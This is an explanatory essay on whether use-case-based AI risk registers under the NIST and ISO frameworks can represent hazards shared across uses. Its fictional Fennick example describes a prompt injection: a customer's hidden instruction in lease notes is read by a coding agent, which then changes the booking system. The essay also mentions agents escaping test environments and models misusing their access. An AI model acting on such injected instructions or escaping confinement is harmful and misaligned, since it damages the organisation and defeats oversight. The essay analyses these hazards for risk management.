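# AI hazards that belong to no single use case, and whether enterprise risk frameworks can represent them

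## How organisations record AI risk

AI risk management means finding out what could go wrong when an organisation uses artificial intelligence (AI), judging how much each danger matters, and deciding what to do about it. Organisations usually do this with lists. An AI inventory lists what an organisation uses AI for, or the AI systems it runs. In a risk assessment, the organisation takes one entry from the inventory and works out what harm could follow from it. It records the results in a risk register, a working list of risks that gives each one's likelihood, its severity, the person responsible for it (the owner) and the measures that limit it (the controls).

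Two documents guide much of this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation.

Some AI hazards belong to no single use case. A model can turn out to have an ability that nobody planned for. An AI agent can escape a test environment meant to confine it. Many deployments can fail together because they run on the same model, and a model can misuse its access inside the company that runs it. Whether a risk record can include these hazards depends on how the record is structured.

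### From a use to a line in the register

Fennick is a fictional company that leases construction machinery. It pays an outside developer for access to a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text. Fennick's lawyers use the model to summarise contracts, its customers ask it about their leases, and its software team uses it to write code.

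Fennick has three AI systems built on one model, meaning one trained network. An AI system is the model together with the software, data, tools and permissions around it. The contract system can read the contract archive. The customer assistant can look up leases in a database. The coding system can read and change Fennick's source code and run tests on it, which makes it an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself towards a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, also distinguishes the model from the system. It describes an agent system as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus the "scaffolding software" that gives it tools.

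A deployment is one AI system at work in one setting. Fennick runs the customer assistant on its public website and on the screens of its call-centre staff, so this system has two deployments. A use case is a specific purpose for which the organisation uses AI. Both deployments serve the same use case, answering customers. Fennick therefore has one model, three systems, four deployments and three use cases, and it bases its inventory on the use cases.

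Fennick did not build the model, so it and the developer know different things. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, notes that the developer of a pre-trained model and the organisation that deploys it in a specific use case can see its risks differently. NIST holds both responsible, but the developer often does not know how customers will use the system, and the deployer may not realise that its own use brings risks the developer never considered.

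The short inventory entry for the customer assistant gives its purpose, the department in charge, its users, the model's supplier and version, the data it can read and the date Fennick approved it. Someone then has to assess the entry, which requires distinguishing hazards from risks. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the fluent, confident false statements that language models sometimes produce. The risk is how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The contract summaries and the customer assistant share this hazard, but their risks differ, because a lawyer who gets a wrong summary still has the contract to check, while a customer who gets a wrong fee may act on it right away.

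NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. According to a note to that definition, people often express risk as a combination of consequences and likelihood, so the two definitions are similar in practice.

Fennick combines them in a common and simple way. It scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 each and multiplies:

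risk score = likelihood × severity

Before launch, the assessor expects the assistant to misquote the fee for ending a lease early. The assessor thinks this will happen several times a year (likelihood 4) and that each mistake will cost a customer money that Fennick can refund (severity 3). The score is 12. Fennick then restricts the assistant to quoting fees from the lease database and has it pass every other fee question to staff. This control lowers the likelihood to 2 and the score to 6, which is the residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment. A real register would have many lines for each use. The example below shows one for each, with scores after controls.

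| Use case | What could go wrong | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Owner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising contracts | A summary omits a liability clause and Fennick signs | 2 | 4 | 8 | Head of legal | A lawyer reads the full contract before signature |
| Answering customers | The assistant quotes a wrong fee for ending a lease early | 2 | 3 | 6 | Head of customer service | Fees come only from the lease database; staff take other fee questions |
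| Writing code | Code with a security flaw reaches the live booking system | 2 | 5 | 10 | Head of software | A second engineer reviews each change; a scanner checks for known flaws |

Fennick refers any risk that scores 10 or more to the managing director, who can pay for more controls, insure against the loss, drop the use or accept the risk. The cut-off reflects the company's risk tolerance, which is its readiness to bear risk to meet its objectives. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own figure.

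The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, also puts purpose first in its framework for examiners who review banks' AI. The framework's sixteen components begin with a system's defined purpose and permitted use, followed by risk classification. A bank may classify risk by the consequences of failure, how much agency it gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The OCC also says that banks should count what AI contributes to the operational, compliance and credit risks they already manage, and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category.

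(The OCC's text has "super intelligence" throughout where an older one would have "AI". US agencies adopted the term in autumn 2026 under an executive order, and it covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence.)

*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, explains how risk registers from single systems and departments feed an enterprise risk profile, which brings together the risks of the whole organisation. AI is one of the technology fields in scope, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains, according to NIST's bulletin *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which invites comments until 7 December 2026. The draft aims to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. Fennick's board learns little from a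 score of 10 for insecure code when the next item is a crane accident. If the software team instead estimates a 5% chance each year of a £2 million loss, the board can compare an expected loss of £100,000 a year with the other items.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and has no certification. It is meant for any organisation, in any sector, that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems. NIST describes it as "use-case agnostic", meaning that the same text should serve a hospital and a leasing company. Its unit of analysis is the AI system, which NIST defines broadly as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Part 1 explains how to think about AI risk and what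 makes a system trustworthy. Part 2 contains the practical material.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These are divided into 19 categories and then 72 subcategories, each a short statement of an outcome the organisation should reach. The organisation decides how to reach it, though a companion Playbook suggests actions. NIST does not intend the Core as a checklist, and an organisation may choose only some of the subcategories.

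The Govern function covers organisation-wide policies, training and lines of responsibility. Fennick's inventory falls under subcategory Govern 1.6, where NIST asks for a way to inventory "AI systems", with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. The names in the owner column fall under Govern 2.1, where NIST asks for documented roles and responsibilities. Govern applies across the other three functions, and NIST expects most users to put it in place before starting on Map.

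Map establishes the context of a particular system. Under Map 1.1, Fennick writes down what the customer assistant is for, who will use it and where. Map 4.2 covers the controls on each component, including the bought-in model. Under Map 5.1, Fennick estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. Suggested sources for the estimates are expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, and feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. By the end of Map, Fennick should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

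Measure is mostly testing. NIST asks for tests before deployment and regularly during operation, in conditions similar to the real setting, and for a record of any risk that the organisation cannot measure. Fennick could put 500 old customer questions to the assistant and count the wrong fees, which would give a firmer estimate than the assessor's guess of "several times a year". Manage covers what the company does with the results. Under Manage 1.2, it ranks the risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and available resources. Under Manage 1.3, it plans its responses to the serious ones, with the same four options that Fennick's managing director has. Under Manage 1.4, it documents the risks that remain for end users and for anyone who acquires the system from it.

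An organisation can adapt the framework by writing a profile, a version of its functions and subcategories for a particular purpose. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes several types. A use-case profile applies the framework to one setting or application, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. A temporal profile describes either how an organisation manages AI risk today (the current profile) or how it wants to (the target profile), and the gaps between the two form a plan of work. Fennick's current profile might show one accuracy test before launch and its target profile a test every quarter. A cross-sectoral profile covers models or applications that organisations can use across many use cases or sectors, such as large language models. NIST does not prescribe a template for any of these.

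The best-known profile, the Generative AI Profile, is cross-sectoral. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote it for systems that produce text, images and other content, and NIST released it in July 2024. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the NIST, ISO and EU texts, reports that the profile identifies twelve areas of risk and suggests more than two hundred actions.

NIST uses the term "use case" more loosely than the definition above. Its workshop slides give two examples of a use case for the framework. One is a bank's facial recognition for new customers, which has a single purpose. The other is a city government that applies the framework to all of its AI tools at once.

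The 2023 version of NIST's framework is still current, but the agency's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carries a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". One reason is the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as future work. In April it released a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure, but it does not appear to have published a draft of the revised framework by early December. The framework has kept its old name so far, even on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which now has the new term as its title.

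### ISO/IEC 42001 and its companions

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which the organisation directs its work with AI. Such a system need not involve software. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks and opportunities across an organisation, without looking at the details of specific applications.

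Clauses 1 to 3 deal with scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which use the same skeleton as ISO's other management standards, such as those for quality and information security:

- Clause 4, context: Fennick considers the intended purpose of its AI systems, determines its own role towards them (developer, provider, customer and so on), and decides how much of the company the management system will cover.
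- Clause 5, leadership: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: the company plans how to assess and treat AI risks, how to assess the impact of its AI systems, and which objectives to set.
- Clause 7, support: it provides money, competent staff and documentation.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the assessments and treatments from clause 6.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors results, audits itself and reports to management.
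- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects what has gone wrong and tries to stop it from happening again.

ISO sums up the cycle as Plan-Do-Check-Act. The impact assessment in clauses 6 and 8 is separate from the risk assessment. It is a formal process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies, so at Fennick it would start with the customer who paid the wrong fee.

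Four annexes follow the clauses. Annex A contains 38 controls under nine control objectives, by Dhiman's count. Fennick need not adopt all 38 and can add its own, but it must write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A company that trains no models, for instance, might leave out some of the development controls and give that as its reason. The standard also requires the organisation to document every risk it has identified, and the statement must reflect those risks and the controls against them. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls, Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D discusses use in different sectors.

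Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard that organisations can be certified against, with audits by accredited bodies. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. It covers the organisation's processes, so Fennick's certificate would show that the company runs a conforming management system, but it would not cover the customer assistant as a product.

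Two companion standards give more detail on parts of the procedure. ISO/IEC 23894 provides guidance on AI risk management, adapted from ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard. ISO/IEC 42005 covers the AI system impact assessment.

Many companies will want to use the NIST and ISO documents together. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches items in its framework to items in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For the inventory in Govern 1.6, NIST refers to the ISO guidance on documenting resources (data, tools, computing systems and people). Dhiman finds such tables useful but thinks they obscure differences, since the NIST framework covers the handling of risk over an AI system's life, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system of the organisation around it.

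## What it means for a framework to be unable to represent a hazard

A factory makes soup, jam and sauce on three production lines, and its safety manager keeps a list of hazards for each line. The soup line has scalds from the kettles, the jam line has broken glass, and the sauce line has a slippery floor. One boiler in an outbuilding supplies steam to all three. The boiler could explode, but even if the manager knows this, the lists have no place to record it because the boiler isn't part of any one line.

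Fennick's register works the same way, with use cases in place of products. A register represents a hazard if it passes four tests:

- The hazard has a name in the records, specific enough that two readers would understand the same thing by it.
- It has an entry of its own, which somebody reviews and updates.
- Somebody could estimate its size from what the records contain.
- The owner of the entry can do something about it.

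A hazard can pass some of these tests and fail others. If Fennick's AI policy mentions "dependence on suppliers" but the risk register has no entry for it, the hazard has only a name. If there is an entry but it has a question mark under likelihood, the hazard still has no size. If Fennick makes its head of customer service responsible for changes in the supplier's model, the hazard has an owner, but one who can only switch off the customer assistant and has no power over the model or the other two systems.

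*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) partly represents hazards that belong to no single use case. Eisenberg and colleagues work at Credo AI, which makes AI governance software, and their framework gives companies 50 risk scenarios and 42 controls. One scenario is an AI system with dangerous capabilities, such as cyber-attack and "self-proliferation" (spreading copies of itself), so the taxonomy includes that hazard. But companies have to tailor the controls to each use case. The framework also doesn't assess how much the controls reduce a risk, and Eisenberg and colleagues call this lack of quantification a critical limitation.

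The owner test has a parallel in public policy. The primer *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that interventions are likely to work better the more precisely policymakers can identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

Fennick's method of multiplying likelihood by severity hides part of a hazard's size. A rare disaster (likelihood 1, severity 5) and a constant nuisance (likelihood 5, severity 1) both score 5. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to this kind of multiplication in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They define risk as a set of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its damage, and a hazard as the same set without the probabilities. They also draw a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much, and they regard the whole curve as a better description of the risk than its average. The size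 of a hazard therefore means both its likelihood and its severity, or the whole curve where many outcomes are possible.

### The register as a function

With one line per use case, Fennick's register is a function. For each use case u, it gives a likelihood p, a severity s, an owner o and a control c:

R(u) = (p(u), s(u), o(u), c(u))

The argument would be the same if R had several lines per use. Every scenario in R would still have to start from a use, which Kaplan and Garrick's list does not require.

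Now let h be the size of some hazard. The register leaves that size unrepresented if two situations, A and B, can have identical registers and different sizes:

R_A(u) = R_B(u) for every use case u, but h(A) ≠ h(B)

Any formula that computes h from the register must give the same h whenever the register is the same. A single pair of situations like A and B, which have the same register but different values of h, therefore shows that no such formula exists, however carefully people fill in the entries.

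Two factories can be such a pair. Factory A has a new boiler, and factory B has a thirty-year-old boiler with a safety valve that sticks. The kettles, jars and floors are the same in both, so the two safety managers have identical lists. Every entry is correct, but an explosion is far more likely in factory B.

The managers could add "loss of steam" to each production line's list, which would help with ordinary stoppages. But a factory with one large boiler would then have the same lists as a factory with three small ones, although a single breakdown can stop all production only in the first. Real factories usually avoid the problem by keeping a separate inspection record for the boiler.

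Any summary loses some information, so the definition should count only differences large enough to change a decision, as when the managing director would accept the risk in situation A but not in situation B. Fennick's five-point scale does not separate a loss of £2 million from one of £2.1 million, but that difference is too small to matter.

A hazard can be missing from a register because the company does not know about it, which is different from the register being unable to represent it. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Before he found it, the man would have said that reaching into the mailbox was safe, but a neighbour's warning would have corrected his list of dangers. To tell the two problems apart, suppose Fennick's assessor learns everything there is to know about a hazard. If the assessor can then enter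 it under some use case, with the right size, the company had only missed it. If it still fits under no use case, the register cannot represent it.

### Three causes of failure

Some hazards have no use case yet. Fennick's model might be able to find security holes in other companies' software. Nobody at Fennick wants it to do this, so the register has no entry where an assessor would consider it. The scores that developers publish for their models show how wide this gap can be. According to the LessWrong post *AI as systems, not just models*, a model's reported score on a test is roughly the best score of any system that someone could build on it:

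reported score of model m ≈ highest score of any system s in S(m)

Here S(m) is the set of all systems built on m, of which Fennick has built three. The system that uses a dangerous ability most fully may be one Fennick never built, and an assessor could study all three without learning that the ability exists.

Other hazards belong to something that many uses share, such as a model, a supplier or a safety filter. Suppose the supplier replaces Fennick's model and the new version has a fault. The entry for each use can include the damage the fault would do there, but no entry has a place to record that all the damage is caused by one fault, or how many uses depend on the same version.

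A hazard can also arise from the way uses interact. Fennick's customer assistant saves customers' messages in the lease notes, and the software team lets its coding agent read those notes when investigating a bug. A customer hides an instruction in a message, and the agent takes it as a command and changes the booking system. The assistant cannot change code and the agent never talks to customers, so an assessor who looked at each use separately could reasonably approve both. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that interactions between AI systems can create risks that are hard to predict by analysing each system in isolation. They organise their search for hazards by aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities and its knowledge of particular fields, instead of by use.

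Shared components are easier to deal with than relations. Fennick can add one record for the model, but the number of relations grows faster than the number of uses. Three uses make three pairs and forty make 780, and some hazards arise only when three or more uses combine. Most pairs will be harmless, but somebody has to work out which ones matter.

These four hazards are difficult to represent in a list of uses for different reasons. An unplanned ability or an escape from a test environment usually has no use case to be listed under. Simultaneous failures happen when several uses depend on the same model. A model that misuses its access inside a company may combine permissions it received for separate purposes, in which case the hazard comes from how the uses are related.

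### The argument step by step

The general argument has five premises and two conclusions.

1. The register has entries for use cases and nothing else.
2. Each entry describes the harm that could come from one use in its own setting.
3. The size of some hazards depends on other facts, such as what the model could do in a system nobody has built, how many uses share a component, or what passes from one use to another.
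4. Those facts can change while every entry stays the same and remains correct.
5. Therefore, two situations can have the same register and hazards of different sizes, so the register leaves the size of those hazards unrepresented.
6. The owner of an entry has authority over one use.
7. Therefore, no owner can deal with a hazard that extends beyond that use.

The premise most open to objection is that entries can stay the same while the hazard changes. If the supplier's new model is worse at reading tables, the customer assistant will misquote more fees, and a good assessor will raise the likelihood in that entry, so the register reflects some facts about the shared model. The argument therefore applies only to harm that does not appear when an assessor looks at the uses one at a time, such as the loss of all three systems on the same day or an attack that passes from the customer assistant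 to the coding agent.

The premise about owners is also weaker in a small company. Fennick's managing director could own all three entries and so have authority over every use. That would solve the ownership problem, but the managing director still couldn't estimate the size of the hazard from the register.

The argument assumes that registers have entries only for use cases. This depends on company practice, and it is false for any company that also keeps records by model or by supplier. The argument shows which hazards a company will have trouble with if its register has only use-case entries, but not that NIST or ISO requires a register of this kind.

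### Three objections

An obvious answer is for Fennick to add an enterprise-wide row to its register, "AI failure across the company", with likelihood 2, severity 5 and the managing director as owner. The hazard would then have a name, a record and an owner with real power. The managing director can limit what all three systems may access or pay for a second supplier, although nobody at Fennick can change the model itself.

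The size is harder to establish. The 2 for likelihood cannot come from the other rows, because those rows could be the same whether the true likelihood was 1 or 4. Fennick would need other information, such as a map of which systems use which version of the model. With that information the row can pass all four tests, but it is then an entry about a model, so the register is no longer just a list of uses. The objection therefore offers a good remedy but does not refute the argument about use-only registers.

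Kaplan and Garrick dealt with an earlier form of this problem. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents for the US government, argued that the list of possible accidents is infinite and that any analysis must leave some out. Kaplan and Garrick proposed an extra category called "other", with its own probability, for every scenario not on the list. Analysts could estimate that probability from evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that no unlisted accident has happened yet, since any that had would be on the list.

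Laplace's rule of succession, a simple application of Bayes' theorem, turns such evidence into a probability. After n years without an event, the probability of the event in the next year is 1/(n + 2). After 98 years, that is 1%. If Fennick has used AI for two years, it is 25%, and that figure comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption that every probability is equally plausible. Experience with the old model also becomes less relevant when a new version replaces it. Fennick could enter a probability in an "other" row, but could not use it to guide spending.

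Garrick later wrote that incompleteness stood out above all other criticisms of quantitative risk analysis, even though he saw nuclear power as the field often considered the most mature. But he and Kaplan had pointed out in 1981 that an analysis of any alternative course of action has the same limitation. A register organised by model would also be incomplete, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer it.

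Another objection is that training and testing are use cases, which is a reasonable reading of the term. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, US guidance to federal agencies defines an AI use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, procures or uses AI for its mission. A model developer could similarly add "testing the next model" to its register. The hazard of an escape would then have a name, a record and an owner who can stop the test or disconnect the network.

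It would only partly pass the size test. Developers test a new model to find out what it can do, and the likelihood of an escape depends on the answer. Results from earlier models can suggest a range, but the new model may fall outside it. The objection also covers only hazards that lacked a use case, not a fault in a shared model or a leak between two uses, and it does not help Fennick, whose supplier does the training. A company could stretch the term further and list "anything the model might do by itself" as a use case. Every hazard would then fit, but only because "use case" would now mean any entry in the register.

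A different objection is that a framework is a process, not a list. NIST and ISO describe policies, reviews and responsibilities, and people in a meeting can discuss any hazard. Eisenberg and colleagues even make the opposite complaint, that the two documents concentrate on organisation-level processes and are too general for managing the risks of particular use cases.

A committee with authority over the whole company can pass the name and owner tests. Whether it passes the record and size tests depends on what it writes down and where it gets its information. Fennick's managing director sees only the risks that score 10 or more. A hazard without an entry has no score, so it never reaches the managing director, even if everyone follows the process. If Fennick instead asked its software team once a year which systems share a model and which can read each other's data, and kept the answers,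 it would have a record and might have enough information to estimate the hazard's size. The objection therefore holds only for a process that gathers its own information about shared components and relations, rather than just reviewing the register.

### The case for organising risk by use

A strong argument for organising risk by use is that severity is often undefined until someone specifies the use. False statements from the same model carry different risks in Fennick's contract summaries than in its answers to customers, so no single severity score for the model could be right for both.

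The best-known version of the argument comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying the context of its use. Their main example is phishing, where an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself can be an ordinary message that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model never sees. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, which would also block honest users.

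Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy, which found that true but misleading content on social media had about fifty times the impact of false content. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are two such defences against phishing.

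Developers could try to give the model more context, but *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety systems usually infer context from the text of the request, where a malicious user can invent it. The paper proposes checking facts about the user that are harder to fake, such as membership of an institution. This supports assessment by use, because the people who run a particular service are often better able to check these facts.

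Tests of a model before deployment can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but did far worse in hospitals. A hospital could have found this out by assessing its own use of the tool, but the validation results would have reassured it. Safety engineers also take context into account. Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

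Assessing risks by use case also has an organisational advantage. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends the use case as the unit of analysis and would have deployers assess the harms of their own uses rather than every possible AI risk. Fennick's head of customer service knows what a wrong fee costs and can change how the assistant looks up fees, but would have little to contribute to an entry on bioweapons. A company that asks every department to consider every AI hazard may get long forms and few useful controls. On this view, someone else, perhaps the developer, has to deal with the remaining risks.

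Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think their argument is weaker for accidents and for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its task in an unintended way. Sexual images of children are an exception to their claim because they are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor originally made the same exception for intimate images of adults made without consent, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented.

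In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that training a model to refuse some requests is useful. O'Keefe's point is about where to intervene, and it is compatible with harm depending on context. For example, stopping a model from producing images of child abuse is a model-level intervention that covers every use.

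Abilities that appear unexpectedly are a harder case. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers do not know what risks will emerge. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Rewarding people who report security flaws and better screening synthetic biology orders would both help, whichever model an attacker used. This is a good answer because a company can prepare for some kinds of damage without predicting the ability that will cause it. If Fennick repairs security flaws in its booking system faster, it will be safer from every attacker. But this control protects the whole company, so it does not belong to any one AI use either.

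In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad range of defences, including alignment (making models behave as intended). They consider resilience the most neglected of these. Their current position is compatible with O'Keefe's reply.

The argument from context is convincing, but a model's context includes more than its use case. It also includes the network connection of a test environment and the other systems that can read the model's output. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that harm often comes from interactions between components. Its example is Hurricane Katrina. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system afterwards because a levee had broken, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Besides assessment by use, the essay describes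 an approach that follows a harm across all the organisations involved.

Fennick's hidden instruction depends on context at every step. It does no harm in the lease notes until the coding agent reads them, and little harm even then if the agent cannot change the booking system. An assessor who accounted for context would have to trace the instruction from one system to the next, and would find part of the problem under "answering customers" and the rest under "writing code".

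## What the NIST and ISO texts allow

Fennick's managers chose to list its AI by use case. In Govern 1.6, NIST asks for an inventory of AI systems, and a company can add its models and suppliers to it. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 is just as flexible and lists "AI use cases, services or products" as possible objects of control. The subject of each assessment matters more than how the inventory is organized, because an assessor who starts from one system will mostly find that system's hazards.

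### Context in the NIST framework

In its chapter on risk, NIST calls the acceptable level of risk "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". It also asks for clear guidelines for assessing the trustworthiness of each AI system an organisation develops or deploys. For Fennick this is mostly good advice, since its contract summaries and answers to customers carry different risks.

The Map function establishes context, and its first category has six subcategories. Map 1.1 covers a system's purpose, users and setting, as well as the laws that apply and the company's own assumptions about the system's uses and risks. Under Map 1.2, people from several disciplines do this work. Map 1.3 covers the company's mission and its goals for AI, Map 1.4 the business value of the use, and Map 1.5 the company's risk tolerances. Under Map 1.6, the people involved settle the system's requirements,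 such as respect for its users' privacy.

Map 1.3 and Map 1.5 apply to Fennick as a whole, but they cover only the company's goals and risk tolerance. An assessor could complete all six subcategories for each of Fennick's three systems without recording that the systems share a model, because Map 4 treats the model as a component of each system. Similarly, in Manage 3.2, NIST asks organisations to monitor pre-trained models "as part of AI system regular monitoring and maintenance", so Fennick could monitor the model separately in each system without ever treating it as a single shared model.

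NIST includes risks "beyond intended use" among the things that Map should help an organisation anticipate. But the subcategories cover capability mainly in Map 3.3, where it helps set the scope of the planned application. An assessor following Map 3.3 would ask whether the model is good enough at looking up fees, but would have no particular reason to ask whether it could break into another company's software.

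If an assessor overlooks a hazard under Map, the testing stage will probably not catch it. Measure 2, which covers tests of trustworthiness, has thirteen subcategories, and eight of them, including those on safety, security, privacy and fairness, contain the phrase "as identified in the map function". Manage 1.3 then deals with the high-priority risks that Map identified. Choosing tests based on context makes sense because nobody can test for everything, but it also means that the first description of a system strongly influences what anyone looks at later.

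Part of NIST's advice on priorities could mislead AI developers in particular. NIST suggests that a system may deserve a lower initial priority if it interacts only with other computer systems and its training data are not sensitive, such as measurements of the physical environment. It adds that organisations should keep assessing such systems, because they can affect safety further downstream. A coding agent in a test environment also interacts only with computers, so a developer that overlooked this caveat could put the agent near the bottom of its list.

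### Passages that reach beyond one use

Other parts of the framework do not depend on a use case. In Measure 3.1, NIST asks organisations to keep identifying "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". Measure 3.2 covers risks that nobody can yet measure well, and Manage 2.3 covers the response to a previously unknown risk. Fennick could use any of these to open an entry for an ability it had not planned for.

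The evidence NIST suggests is narrower than the aim. Its examples in Measure 3.1 are intended and actual performance "in deployed contexts". An ability that none of Fennick's systems uses would not show up in that evidence, and an agent that escapes during testing may do so before it is deployed. These are only examples, so a company may use other evidence, such as the capability tests its supplier publishes.

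NIST notes that risk can come from a bought-in component itself as well as from how the buyer uses it, and so accepts that some risks exist apart from any use. Govern 6.2 adds contingency processes for failures in third-party AI systems that the organisation considers high-risk. If Fennick judges risk one use at a time, it might not consider its supplier's model high-risk, because losing any one of summaries, the customer assistant or coding help for a day is only a nuisance. Losing all three on the same day could be worse, but assessing each use separately would not show this.

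NIST also includes society, the environment and the planet among those that AI can harm, and Map 5 covers impacts on society. These provisions expand who and what counts as harmed, but not which causes of harm are considered. For example, an assessor can record that a hiring system harms a whole community without recording anything about forty other employers who use the same model.

In the passage with the widest reach, NIST says that if an AI system presents unacceptable risk, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risk. Since this covers development, it applies to a model that has no use yet. But NIST sets no threshold for deciding that a catastrophic risk is present. In the same chapter, it warns that a risk is not necessarily high or low just because nobody can measure it. A developer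 that could not measure the chance of the model escaping would therefore get little help in deciding whether to stop.

Before the framework's release, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at UC Berkeley tried to get more into it by drafting guidance that NIST could copy, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022). They worried that general-purpose models could have unexpected abilities and fail in several high-stakes fields at once. They could point to NIST's own 2021 concept paper, which referred to "managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" of AI systems.

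Barrett and colleagues' draft included catastrophic risks in assessments of a single project or a whole enterprise. They took a severity scale from NIST's existing guidance on risk assessment and added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. They left harder matters for later, including a separate profile for general-purpose AI. In a February 2023 revision, after NIST had released version 1.0, they wrote that NIST had so far addressed catastrophic risks more by describing them as challenges for the framework than by giving detailed guidance. The framework's passage on stopping supports their point, because it covers what an organisation should do about a catastrophic risk but not how to find one.

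In a later, harsher audit, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers examined the NIST framework and two European documents line by line, and four industry experts checked the results. They found 136 security concerns in the three texts, with gaps on third-party components and unforeseen uses, and calculated that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed. That percentage is based on the auditors' own list, which includes any recommendation that could compromise security if an organisation followed it as written. The auditors acknowledge that the documents had other aims and that the problems come from organisations using them as security guides. The audit is therefore good evidence of vague wording, but it does not show that the framework misses two thirds of all AI risks.

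### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's July 2024 supplement to the framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, is more explicit. It distinguishes three levels at which a risk may exist: the individual model or system, the application (a specific use case), and the ecosystem, meaning anything beyond a single system or organisation. One example of an ecosystem risk is the spread of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and can fail together. NIST adds that measures against risks at one level may not suit another.

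Monoculture is not one of the profile's twelve risk areas. The closest is "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", which includes outputs that are too uniform. In that section, NIST describes foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many systems) as possible "single points of failure". A footnote offers a grouping of the twelve areas that puts homogenisation with the technical risks of models, and privacy, environmental impact and intellectual property in an ecosystem group. A company that followed this grouping would classify monoculture as a technical model risk. That is sensible for Fennick's shared model, but it leaves out the other organisations that depend on the model.

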